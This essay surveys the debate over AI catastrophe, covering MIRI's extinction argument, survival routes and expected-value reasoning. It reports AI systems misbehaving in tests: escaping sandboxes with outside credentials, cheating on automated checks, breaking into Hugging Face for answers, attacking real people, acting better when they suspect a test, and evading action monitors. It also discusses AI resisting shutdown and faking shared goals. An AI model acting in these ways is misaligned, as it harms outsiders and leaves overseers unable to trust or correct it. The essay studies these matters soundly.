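# Is AI catastrophe inevitable, and how are the benefits of advanced AI weighed against its risks?

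## The two questions and the terms they need

An AI catastrophe is harm from artificial intelligence on the scale of civilisation: human extinction, the permanent loss of human control, or deaths in the hundreds of millions. Philosophers and computer scientists have debated the possibility for at least two decades. The debate reached the general public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, because he thought its work was too dangerous. His colleague Evan Hubinger then put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, according to Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*.

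Some people who expect an AI disaster think it follows from the technology itself, some blame the race to build it, and others think different choices could still avoid it. People also disagree about how to compare the risk with AI's possible benefits, such as new medicines, faster economic growth and machines that take over dangerous work. That comparison matters only if disaster can be avoided.

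### Catastrophe, superintelligence and alignment

Catastrophe is a wide category. Extinction risk, the probability that every human dies, is its narrowest and worst part. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that campaigns against building superhuman AI, told Scripps News that he means "literally everyone on the planet dying". *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) is slightly broader, covering scenarios that kill all or almost all humans. A survey of the philosophical arguments, *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini), also includes threats to human autonomy and potential, so its definition would cover a world where everybody survives under the rule of machines.

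These differences matter most when somebody quotes a P(doom), the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Some speakers mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has given a 10% to 20% probability of extinction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 25% probability of things going "really, really badly", as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports. Amodei's description presumably covers extinction and a good deal more, so one person could hold both estimates without contradiction.

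Superintelligence means an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task. MIRI's *The Problem* adds that such a system would surpass humans in economic, scientific and military capacities. Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, discusses a slightly different concept, "powerful AI", which he defines as a model smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for weeks, and running as millions of copies at once.

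The nearest existing thing is frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT series. A narrow system is an AI or robot for one kind of task, such as driving or predicting protein shapes. The chess program Stockfish, for example, plays better than any human and pursues a win relentlessly, but it can only play chess. This distinction matters when weighing benefits, because the lives a narrow system saves are not in themselves a reason to build a superintelligence.

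Alignment means making an AI's goals and behaviour match what its developers and society intend. This is difficult partly because developers do not write a modern AI's behaviour line by line. In reinforcement learning, a common method, they run the system on a task, score the result, and adjust the system to score higher next time. Bales and colleagues describe a system that was meant to win a boat race in a video game but steered in circles collecting points, because its designers had rewarded it for points rather than for winning. Another system learned to gather shields, which protected it from monsters, and kept gathering them where there were no monsters, because it had learned a habit that suited only its training. These failures did no harm in a game, but the worry is that a similar mismatch could occur in a system too capable for people to correct.

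Some researchers define alignment more broadly than others. For superintelligence, MIRI uses the term to mean robustly directing the system at an intended objective, whereas the glossary in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) requires AI to pursue "human values and interests". A superintelligence that faithfully served a dictator might count as aligned under MIRI's definition but not under the glossary's.

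### Four claims that people call "inevitable"

At least four claims about AI go by this one word:

1. Fatalism: disaster will come whatever anyone does.
2. Conditional inevitability: disaster is near certain if a certain thing is done, above all if someone builds superintelligence with present methods.
3. Default outcome: disaster is what happens if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it.
4. Unstoppable development: nobody can stop the building of ever more powerful AI, whether or not it ends badly.

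MIRI holds a very strong form of the conditional claim. It expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding or methods, and its research leadership puts the probability above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. But MIRI wrote *The Problem* to recommend such a response. The publisher's summary of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's book-length version of the case, likewise says it is "not too late to change course". Critics sometimes miss this. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), a study of how rival groups picture the future of AI, calls MIRI's narrative "explicitly fatalistic", but the same passage acknowledges that MIRI sees a narrow window for intervention, which is inconsistent with fatalism.

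In January 2026 Amodei held almost the reverse combination of views. He called the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief", presumably because people who think nothing can help will not try anything. He also denied that misalignment is inevitable, or even probable, from first principles, and thought the pessimists mistake "a vague conceptual argument" about incentives for proof. But he saw the building of advanced AI as nearly inevitable. He wrote that stopping or even substantially slowing the technology was "fundamentally untenable", since other companies would build it nearly as fast and authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies held back. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) mentions that he later asked for the pace to slow.

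Technological determinism is the idea that a technology follows its own internal logic and dictates social change. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that this understates how far institutions and interests steer what gets built. The idea has still had practical effects. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found the assumption throughout the industry's testimony. William Dally of the chipmaker NVIDIA told senators that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Richard Blumenthal came to regard a pause as unfeasible. *AI is not inevitable*, an essay by the founder of the campaign group Evitable, counters that AI depends on concentrated supply chains for chips, which governments could close down, so the barriers to stopping it are "political, not technical". The essay argues that the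 risk is not worth taking while an alternative exists, not that disaster is certain. Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* expects something smarter to replace today's humanity, but its writer does not mind and thinks of the successors as his grandchildren.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, makes the default claim. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he answered Amodei that if AI does not become catastrophic, it will be "because we acted wisely". In November 2026 he wrote about recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If RSI happens as fast as current trends suggest, he expects it to go "quite poorly" and probably to kill everyone. He also writes that "perhaps it goes well" and that "We could stop the labs", so he is not claiming that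 catastrophe is nearly certain or that development is unstoppable. The British government has put forward a much milder version. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the government's AI Security Institute warned that, if trends continue, AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, and that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement on guardrails.

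Fatalism has few clear adherents. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy comes closest. When an interviewer for Info-Tech Research Group asked about his 99.99% probability of human extinction from AI within a hundred years, he answered, "Keep adding nines." He then said that the figure rests on a chain of assumptions, beginning with the creation of AI that matches humans across the board. In another interview, summarised by The Singju Post (2026), he argued that humanity had already lost the battle for control over superintelligence, but he still urged a turn towards narrow AI, advice that makes sense only if such a turn is still possible. A complete fatalist would have to remove every "if" and "unless" from the list above and hold that no change of method or special effort could help.

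Two of the other claims together lead to fatalism, the view that nothing will help. The first is that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, and the second is that nobody can stop companies from building it that way. MIRI accepts the first and denies the second, while Amodei in January denied the first and accepted the second, so neither reaches that conclusion. Unlike fatalism, both positions leave a great deal for policy to do. If MIRI is right, governments can forbid the dangerous project. If Amodei was right in January, they cannot stop it but can affect who builds powerful AI first and how carefully.

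### How to weigh a risk against a benefit

The expected value of a choice is the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a health ministry can approve a drug that has a 90% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 10% chance of killing 5,000 people. The expected value of approving it is 900 minus 500, a gain of 400 lives.

The break-even risk is the probability of catastrophe at which expected benefits and expected losses are equal. If the benefit is *B*, the loss is *L* and the probability of catastrophe is *p*, they are equal when (1 − *p*)*B* = *pL*, which gives *p* = *B*/(*B* + *L*). For the drug, that is 1,000/6,000, or about 17%. If the possible loss were 99,000 lives instead of 5,000, the break-even risk would be only 1%.

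Irreversibility means that nobody can undo a loss, and it can make waiting valuable. If a year's trial would reveal for certain whether the drug is deadly, but the delay would lose 50 lives, waiting is worth 900 minus 50, or 850 lives, compared with 400 for approving the drug at once. But if the ministry could withdraw a bad drug after only 100 deaths, approving it at once would be worth 890 lives, more than waiting. Extinction can't be reversed, but people disagree about whether delaying AI would teach anyone enough to justify the losses from the delay.

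Some comparisons weigh deaths against money. The value of a statistical life is the amount of money governments assign to preventing one death, inferred from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, the value is $10 million, because together they would pay that much to prevent one death on average. The inference is much less reliable for large risks. By the same arithmetic, a person should accept a 10% chance of death for $1 million, but many would refuse.

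Weighing the benefits against the risks also requires deciding whose losses count. On the person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist, or will exist anyway, count. The impersonal view also counts the loss of possible future generations. With 8.3 billion people alive today, a 1% risk of extinction amounts to 83 million expected deaths on the person-affecting view. If survival would lead to 80 billion more people, the impersonal view adds 800 million lives to the expected loss, for a total of 883 million. That total rises with the assumed size of the future population, so two people who agree on the probability of extinction can differ enormously about how much risk is acceptable.

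### What AI can do in December 2026

Nobody has built a superintelligence, but frontier AI now does some things that no human had managed. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The proof runs to 17 million lines of code, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with proof-checking software the next day, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* counts it as the latest of hundreds of long-standing mathematical problems that AI has solved since September. In British government tests, OpenAI's newest models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, broke into a simulated, well-defended company network without human help, according to Infosecurity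 Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AI also speeds up its own development. METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, estimated that in October Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae reports that METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI. AI's judgement lags behind these abilities. In a test included in METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Understanding AI leaves open whether the Riemann proof means that superintelligence is near or whether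 the ability behind it extends little beyond mathematics and code.

### The ten cases

Three cases concern inevitability, each bearing on a different claim from the list: MIRI's argument that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, an account of four ways humanity could survive, and the dispute over whether anyone can stop the race. Two formal models follow, one by the economist Charles Jones and one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Both state the tradeoff between benefit and risk explicitly, so readers can see which assumption produces which answer.

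Any such model needs a figure for the benefits. Three bodies of evidence show how solid that figure might be: the record of automation in dangerous jobs; the results so far in science, medicine and software security; and the effects on economic growth and employment. The last two cases are about decisions that politicians and companies faced while both disputes were unsettled. One is California's pair of AI safety bills, and the other is the 2026 proposal to slow AI development, together with the White House accord.

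## The argument that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone

MIRI builds its case for near-certain extinction as a chain of claims. Two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, put much the same case to general readers in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The chain has five steps:

1. AI will come to exceed human ability at nearly every mental task.
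2. Training shapes how a system behaves, but it does not let developers choose the system's goals, which will very likely be the wrong ones.
3. Most goals give a capable system reasons to acquire resources and avoid shutdown, which brings it into conflict with people.
4. A far more capable system would win that conflict.
5. There is no second try, because nobody would survive to correct the mistake.

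The claim is conditional. A better method might invalidate the step about goals, and a ban would prevent superintelligence from being built, so MIRI asks governments for an international treaty against building it. Yudkowsky has sometimes sounded more fatalistic. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book, recalls his post of April 1, 2022, ostensibly a joke, which announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", since humanity was not going to solve alignment "or even try very hard". But that was a prediction of how people would act, and the book calls on them to act differently.

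To reach MIRI's figure of more than 90%, the argument's five steps must have an average probability of about 98%, each judged on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. Someone who gives each step 80% ends up at 33%. Clara Collier's critical review, *More Was Possible*, describes the book as full of "premises that aren't fully explained", and even one badly explained premise greatly weakens the case for a figure above 90%. It weakens the case for worrying less, because most people would still find a one-in-three chance of extinction intolerable.

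### Why AI might not stop at the human level

MIRI argues from history that once computers can do a task at all, they rarely stay level with people for long. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. One program, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed every human player after three days of training without human games. MIRI also expects AI to surpass people because of its hardware. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and a company can give an AI ten times as much computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. The human brain could not evolve to scale up this way, because a much larger brain would have required a much wider birth canal, which would have made walking harder.

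Go is a poor model for much of the world, though. It has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from every result. Nobody can fight a war millions of times to learn what works, and a drug trial takes as long as the drug takes to act, however fast the researcher thinks. AI in 2026 is much stronger in mathematics than in research judgement, which fits this objection well.

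It also fits MIRI's prediction of "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills" in weaker systems. Slow experiments may delay an AI that surpasses people at everything, but they are no reason to expect progress to stop at the human level in particular. As of December 2026, this is probably the hardest of the five steps to deny.

### Goals that nobody chose

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains that large language models are "grown, not built", meaning that researchers run data through a network of simulated neurons until it works, and nobody really knows how it works. Training rewards behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. A system that aims to help its users and a system that aims at high scores will act alike as long as helping earns high scores. People often compare this with natural selection,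 which favoured ancestors who left many descendants but produced humans, who enjoy sex and invented contraception to avoid having children.

A wrong goal can be dangerous without being hostile. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets out the standard argument before criticising it, and gives the example of one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Everything could be a red cube, so the aims are compatible, but if both projects might fail for lack of energy, the two people are in conflict. Energy, money, computing power and continued existence are useful for almost any aim, so researchers call them instrumental goals. A system that aimed only to prove theorems would still have a reason to take over more computers and to prevent anyone from switching it off.

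Grace doubts that AI systems must have goals in the sense this argument requires. The argument works for a utility maximiser, a system that always does whatever best promotes the outcome it ranks highest, because control over everything would usually help. But a system can reliably bring about an outcome without being a maximiser. She imagines a robot made of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North", which tidies a house but never looks for strange new ways to do so. Such a robot would have no reason to resist shutdown. Grace thinks customers may well prefer something closer to the robot than to the maximiser, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways.

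Some theorists expect systems to drift towards the maximising end anyway, because an agent with inconsistent preferences works against itself and so has a reason to make them consistent. Grace replies that the agent's attempts to do this may not succeed. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, rates bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it notices that it is inconsistent about oranges and pears and decides to rate them equally too, its preferences will still be circular.

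Part of Grace's objection has weakened since 2022, when she described a possible future in which customers mostly wanted systems like the text and image generators of the time, which turn an input into an output without trying to achieve anything in the world. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies increasingly use AI as agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps and with growing autonomy. A system that works around obstacles for hours or days is closer to the kind MIRI fears. But persisting at an assigned task is still far from wanting to control everything, so her distinction still holds.

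Grace also asks whether the goals would be wrong enough to kill anyone. People's values differ, so an AI with values within the human range might leave the future no worse off, on average, than if other humans had shaped it. Yudkowsky has argued that value is fragile. If a single component such as boredom were left out, the best possible future by the remaining values might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace compares this to saying that faces are fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. Image generators trained on many photographs almost never leave out the nose, though a child drawing a face from memory does. She suggests that a philosopher listing human values from memory might also leave out something important. A system that learned those values from data would make smaller mistakes.

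She acknowledges the main exception, which is that training might accidentally produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to share its developers' goals until it is free to pursue its own, which could be almost anything. Faces and values also differ in a way that favours MIRI. A face generator only has to produce more faces like those it has seen, but a superintelligence would have to make choices that no examples had covered.

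Other critics point to existing models, which learned from an enormous amount of human writing, mostly do what people ask and refuse many harmful requests. These critics infer that training seems to have given the models something like decent values. But developers trained the models to behave decently, and the models would do so whether they had decent goals or merely aimed to score well. Better evidence comes from cases where these aims would lead to different behavior, such as when cheating would earn a better score.

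### Winning the conflict, and learning from mistakes

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the conflict to be hopelessly one-sided, like a match between a modern chess program and the best human player. But in chess both sides start with the same pieces. A program that started with only its king and pawns would lose to a decent club player. An AI would start without an army or factories. It would depend on people to run the power stations that supply its computers, and some of those people would have other AIs to help them.

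But an AI need not start a fight from that position. The argument Grace sets out includes a slower route, in which AI systems gradually come to control the future because they are better than people at gaining power and resources. Companies already give AI agents access to their code and networks, and the more access they give, the smaller the AI's disadvantage becomes. The slower route makes an AI victory more plausible, but it also gives people longer to notice what is happening, which weakens the claim that there is no second try.

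When a bridge collapses, engineers usually find out why and build the next one differently. MIRI worries that people would not survive to learn from the failure of a system able to defeat humanity, so methods developed on weaker systems would have to work the first time on a stronger one. Optimists expect failures to grow gradually, so that engineers can learn the necessary lessons from small ones before large ones become possible.

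Events in the summer of 2026 tested this hope. While researchers were evaluating models from OpenAI and Anthropic for hacking ability, some of the models took harmful action against companies and people outside the tests. In the best-known case, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face to get the answers to the problem they were working on, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*. The break-in is also a modest real example of an instrumental goal, since access to another company's computers was useful to the models only as a means to a better result.

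People did learn something from the incidents. After its own tests led to one of them, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest hacking evaluations. It then restricted internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran, and by October it could resume most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). But Transformer points out that people took at least several days to detect the behaviour in every case, and sometimes weeks or months. Such delays still allow people to learn from a few break-ins, but they would be much too long if a system needed only a week to put itself beyond control.

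### How often models misbehave

Misbehaviour in tests is the most direct evidence on the step about goals. Anthropic put its recent Claude models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. Most of the tasks were impossible without leaving the sandbox, so a well-behaved model would have had to give up on them. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2, released in November, in 3.1%. The models grew more capable over the same period, so greater ability does not always bring more misbehaviour.

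Anthropic rates the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees, but he has doubts about the company's practice of supporting that rating by listing what has changed since its last assessment. Each change can look too small to matter while together they gradually make the original argument false.

The startup Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat, for instance by passing an automatic check without doing the task, and has found large differences between companies. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that, across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1% of the time. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates of 50.9% for Grok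 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The figures depend heavily on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that on CheatBench, a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 was the most honest model but still had an 11% chance of cheating. The runner-up had a 39% chance, and Grok had 78%. Still, both tests found a very wide gap between the best and worst models. If cheating simply followed from the technology, it would be hard to explain why some companies' models cheat so much less.

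Gray Swan wants the rate of cheating to be very close to zero, because agents get chances to cheat many times a day. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent with 1,000 such chances would cheat about eight times. According to The Decoder, AISI found attempted cheating in every frontier model it tested on hacking tasks, and warns that a constant rate could do more harm as models become more capable. The cheating supports MIRI's claim that training instils something other than what developers intended. But it is weak evidence that what training instils would be deadly in a superintelligence, because a model that cheats in these tests is taking a shortcut to a result that someone asked for.

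The British incident, in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to its task during an AISI evaluation, yields more worrying evidence. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. Ignorance of the harm cannot explain those attacks. MIRI's supporters have long argued that a system can know what people value without acting on it, and these attacks are a small example.

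Results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are mixed. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, it triggered roughly half as many serious warnings of misalignment as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. But in AISI's simulated hacking tests, it completed an attack on outsiders in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor. It did this substantially less often when the researchers told it that anything they had not listed was off limits. That looks more like bad judgement about the limits of a task than a settled aim to do harm, though such bad judgement would still be alarming in a system that nobody could stop.

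### Models that suspect a test

Nearly all these rates come from tests, and models often suspect they are being tested. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, said so more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic thinks this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested in 96% of runs in a British test before release.

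This matters because a model may behave better when it suspects a test. In 2025, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 "would generally behave unusually well" after recognising a test, Tangermann reported in *Anthropic Safety Researchers Run Into Trouble*. If Mythos 5.2 does the same, part of the fall from 39% to 3.1% could be because it recognises tests better, not because its goals are better, and the rates alone are not enough to tell how much each contributed.

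A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. When Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the British incident, Mythos 5 frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of a simulation, and attacked them. Whether suspicion improves or worsens behaviour, a test differs from ordinary work. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), OpenAI found that six of its models wrote that they might be in an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes it examined from real use of its coding agent.

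The difference would be much greater with a superintelligence. Its first real chance to take control would be a situation that no test had fully reproduced, and it could no longer expect people to correct it. Low rates of misbehaviour in today's models therefore cannot establish that a much stronger system would be safe. Nor can high rates establish that it would kill everyone, because clumsy cheating has little in common with a successful takeover beyond being something developers didn't want.

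A sceptic may object that MIRI's argument then becomes impossible to refute, because bad behaviour confirms it and good behaviour might be an act. The objection is partly fair. If models misbehave less as they improve, in real use as well as in tests, that would be a reason to be less confident that wrong goals are very likely. It would be a much stronger reason if developers could reliably tell whether a model has good goals or is only acting as if it does.

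### Whether anyone could tell

Developers now rely largely on monitors, often other AI models, to review an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before acting. Taylor and colleagues, who tested models for AISI before their release, found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. One of these properties is a model's need to write out its reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its reasoning, solved problems that would take a strong student in mathematics competitions about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

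AISI also had models try to leave simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of all runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of the total. The model's safeguards were switched off and the researchers had asked it to try, so the result mainly measures ability. Anthropic's 3.1% is closer to a measure of inclination, which training appears to have reduced. The ability is growing, however, and it determines how much harm the remaining failures could do.

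The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. But giving a monitor more information does not always help. Exame describes a simulation in which one OpenAI model missed 19% of another's violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it could also read the full reasoning. OpenAI has not explained the difference.

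These findings are better evidence about much stronger systems than any single rate of cheating, because they concern a change that comes with greater ability. In OpenAI's study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent, though they call the measures behind this forecast imperfect. AISI sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself, and its summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), describes the underlying difficulty as "Alignment is not solved".

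Another way to check a model's goals is interpretability, the study of how a network's internal activity produces its behaviour. A complete account of that process would answer much of MIRI's argument, because developers could look for a bad goal directly instead of guessing from what the model does. Anthropic's interpretability team pursued such an account for years. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misalignment that a model does not put into words and tracing the causes of bad behaviour. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change by the end of 2025, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains.

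The change has two causes. Lindsey writes that more of the models' thinking now happens without appearing in their written reasoning, which increases the need for other ways to monitor them. The complete account has also proved hard to achieve. Astral Codex Ten describes how researchers found a pattern of activity that seemed to stand for "God", then saw it respond to any vaguely religious text and sometimes to unrelated text. Different teams that mapped the same model produced different maps.

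MIRI's condition, that developers build superintelligence with "anything like the field's current technical understanding", therefore still fits the state of the field. But developers may not need a complete account of how a network works. Doctors diagnosed many diseases long before anyone understood the cell, and a tool that reliably detected deception would be valuable even if no one understood the rest of the network. Anthropic already runs monitors that draw on such tools, though Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

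## Four ways humanity could survive, and what experts estimate

MIRI starts from how companies train AI and reasons forwards to extinction. Three philosophers start from survival instead. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, reduce the case for doom to two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and they see two main ways for each to fail:

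1. Technical barrier: the science proves too hard, so nobody builds extremely powerful AI.
2. Ban: humanity forbids the research that would lead to it.
3. Goals that spare us: AI becomes extremely powerful but has no reason to destroy humanity.
4. Detection and shutdown: some powerful systems do aim to destroy humanity, but people reliably catch and disable them.

In the paper, doom means that within the next few thousand years humanity goes extinct, suffers a drastic, lasting fall in population, or loses the ability to make meaningful choices. A world where machines govern but leave people mostly free in their private lives counts as survival, though many would call it a catastrophe.

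### The difficulty with each route

One argument for a technical barrier is that intelligence may be a collection of separate abilities rather than a single quantity that engineers can keep increasing. Other sceptics have argued that enlarging language models will never teach them to plan, or that the supply of human writing to train on will run out. The argument about planning looks weaker now that models carry out long tasks in many steps. Cappelen and colleagues reply that technical obstacles like these may matter for decades but are unlikely to matter for thousands of years. They also think AI could destroy humanity without being superintelligent, if millions of systems with roughly human ability controlled much of the world's economy and weapons.

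A ban has to stop developers from racing to build powerful AI. Whoever builds it first expects to keep most of the reward, while everyone shares the risk, so even developers who agree about the danger may carry on. A ban also depends on developers agreeing that the danger exists, and that agreement may be growing. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

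Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is one of the likelier ways to get a ban. The 1979 meltdown at Three Mile Island injured nobody, yet it helped hold back nuclear power in the United States for decades. But cars kill over a million people a year and remain legal. They expect an accident to lead to a ban only if it is large, clearly the AI's fault and hard to prevent with a small fix. The break-ins of summer 2026 were much too small to do so, and evaluators responded with fixes such as restricting internet access.

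This means safety work could backfire by preventing an accident that would have led to a ban. In the paper's example, a safety tool stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the tool and destroys humanity. The paper recommends using accidents and near misses to win support for a ban, without concluding that people should let accidents happen. This seems sensible, because a well-publicised near miss might persuade governments without killing anyone.

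On the third route, an AI could spare humanity without being good. It could be absorbed in pure mathematics, or leave for space. But companies have little use for an AI like that. If one flew away without harming anybody, its makers would build another that they could employ. A useful AI worker promotes its employer's interests against those of rivals, so the authors expect it to come into conflict with people. It would also compete with people for energy and might resist human control. The point about rivals is weaker than the others, since a lawyer also works for one side against another without becoming an enemy of humanity.

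Detection and shutdown would have to work for a very long time, even though human overseers make mistakes and an off switch can fail. If the risk of destruction were 0.1% a year, humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and a 5% chance of lasting 3,000. The natural reply is that AI could also help people make AI safer. If the yearly risk started at 0.1% and halved every decade, the total risk would be only about 2%, no matter how much time passed. So the disagreement is mostly about whether the risk would fall quickly and stay low. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that it would, because existing safeguards may be inadequate for a while after each new ability appears, and because developers who have a safe system will be tempted to make it more powerful.

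### Which routes the sceptics rely on

People who doubt that AI will destroy humanity usually rely on one or more of these routes. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change the economy because businesses had to reorganise around it. They expect people to stay in control through ordinary means such as monitoring AI systems and limiting their access. This is mainly the detection route, but slow adoption also acts as something like a barrier, because it leaves time to correct mistakes even if the models keep improving.

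Another popular argument holds that people would pass several checkpoints before a superintelligence could harm them, and could stop at any of them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) traces it to several writers who have different checkpoints in mind. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is "don't build one", which amounts to the ban. Blake Richards and his co-authors point out that an AI would need people to supply its energy and chips until the economy was fully automated, and that governments need not give it weapons. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had detection and shutdown in mind when he asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to kill them and turn off the computers.

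Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints after superintelligence are nearly useless. Such a system could earn money on financial markets, hack into weapons systems and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to shut it down. They find the earlier checkpoint more promising, but people would have to recognise a dangerous system before building it and then agree to stop. No AI company paused when an open letter in 2023 asked them to do so for six months.

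Their reply to the later checkpoints assumes a system that is already overwhelmingly capable. Weaker systems will come first, and people may be able to stop those. But Schmidt's confidence that people would notice looks less justified after the summer of 2026, when some break-ins went undetected for weeks or months. The argument also concludes only that people can prevent disaster, which someone who expects disaster can accept while doubting that they will.

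### Multiplying the failures

Doom requires all four routes to fail, so Cappelen and colleagues estimate its probability by multiplying four numbers:

P(doom) = *f*₁ × *f*₂ × *f*₃ × *f*₄

Here *f*₁ is the probability that there is no technical barrier. Each later *f* is the probability that a route fails, given that all the earlier ones have failed. If each is 50%, the result is 6.25%, or about 6%. If each is 90%, it is about 66%. The authors work through five imaginary people's estimates:

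| Person | Barrier fails | Ban fails | Goals fail to spare us | Detection fails | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 90% | 80% | 50% | 60% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 95% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 65.6% |

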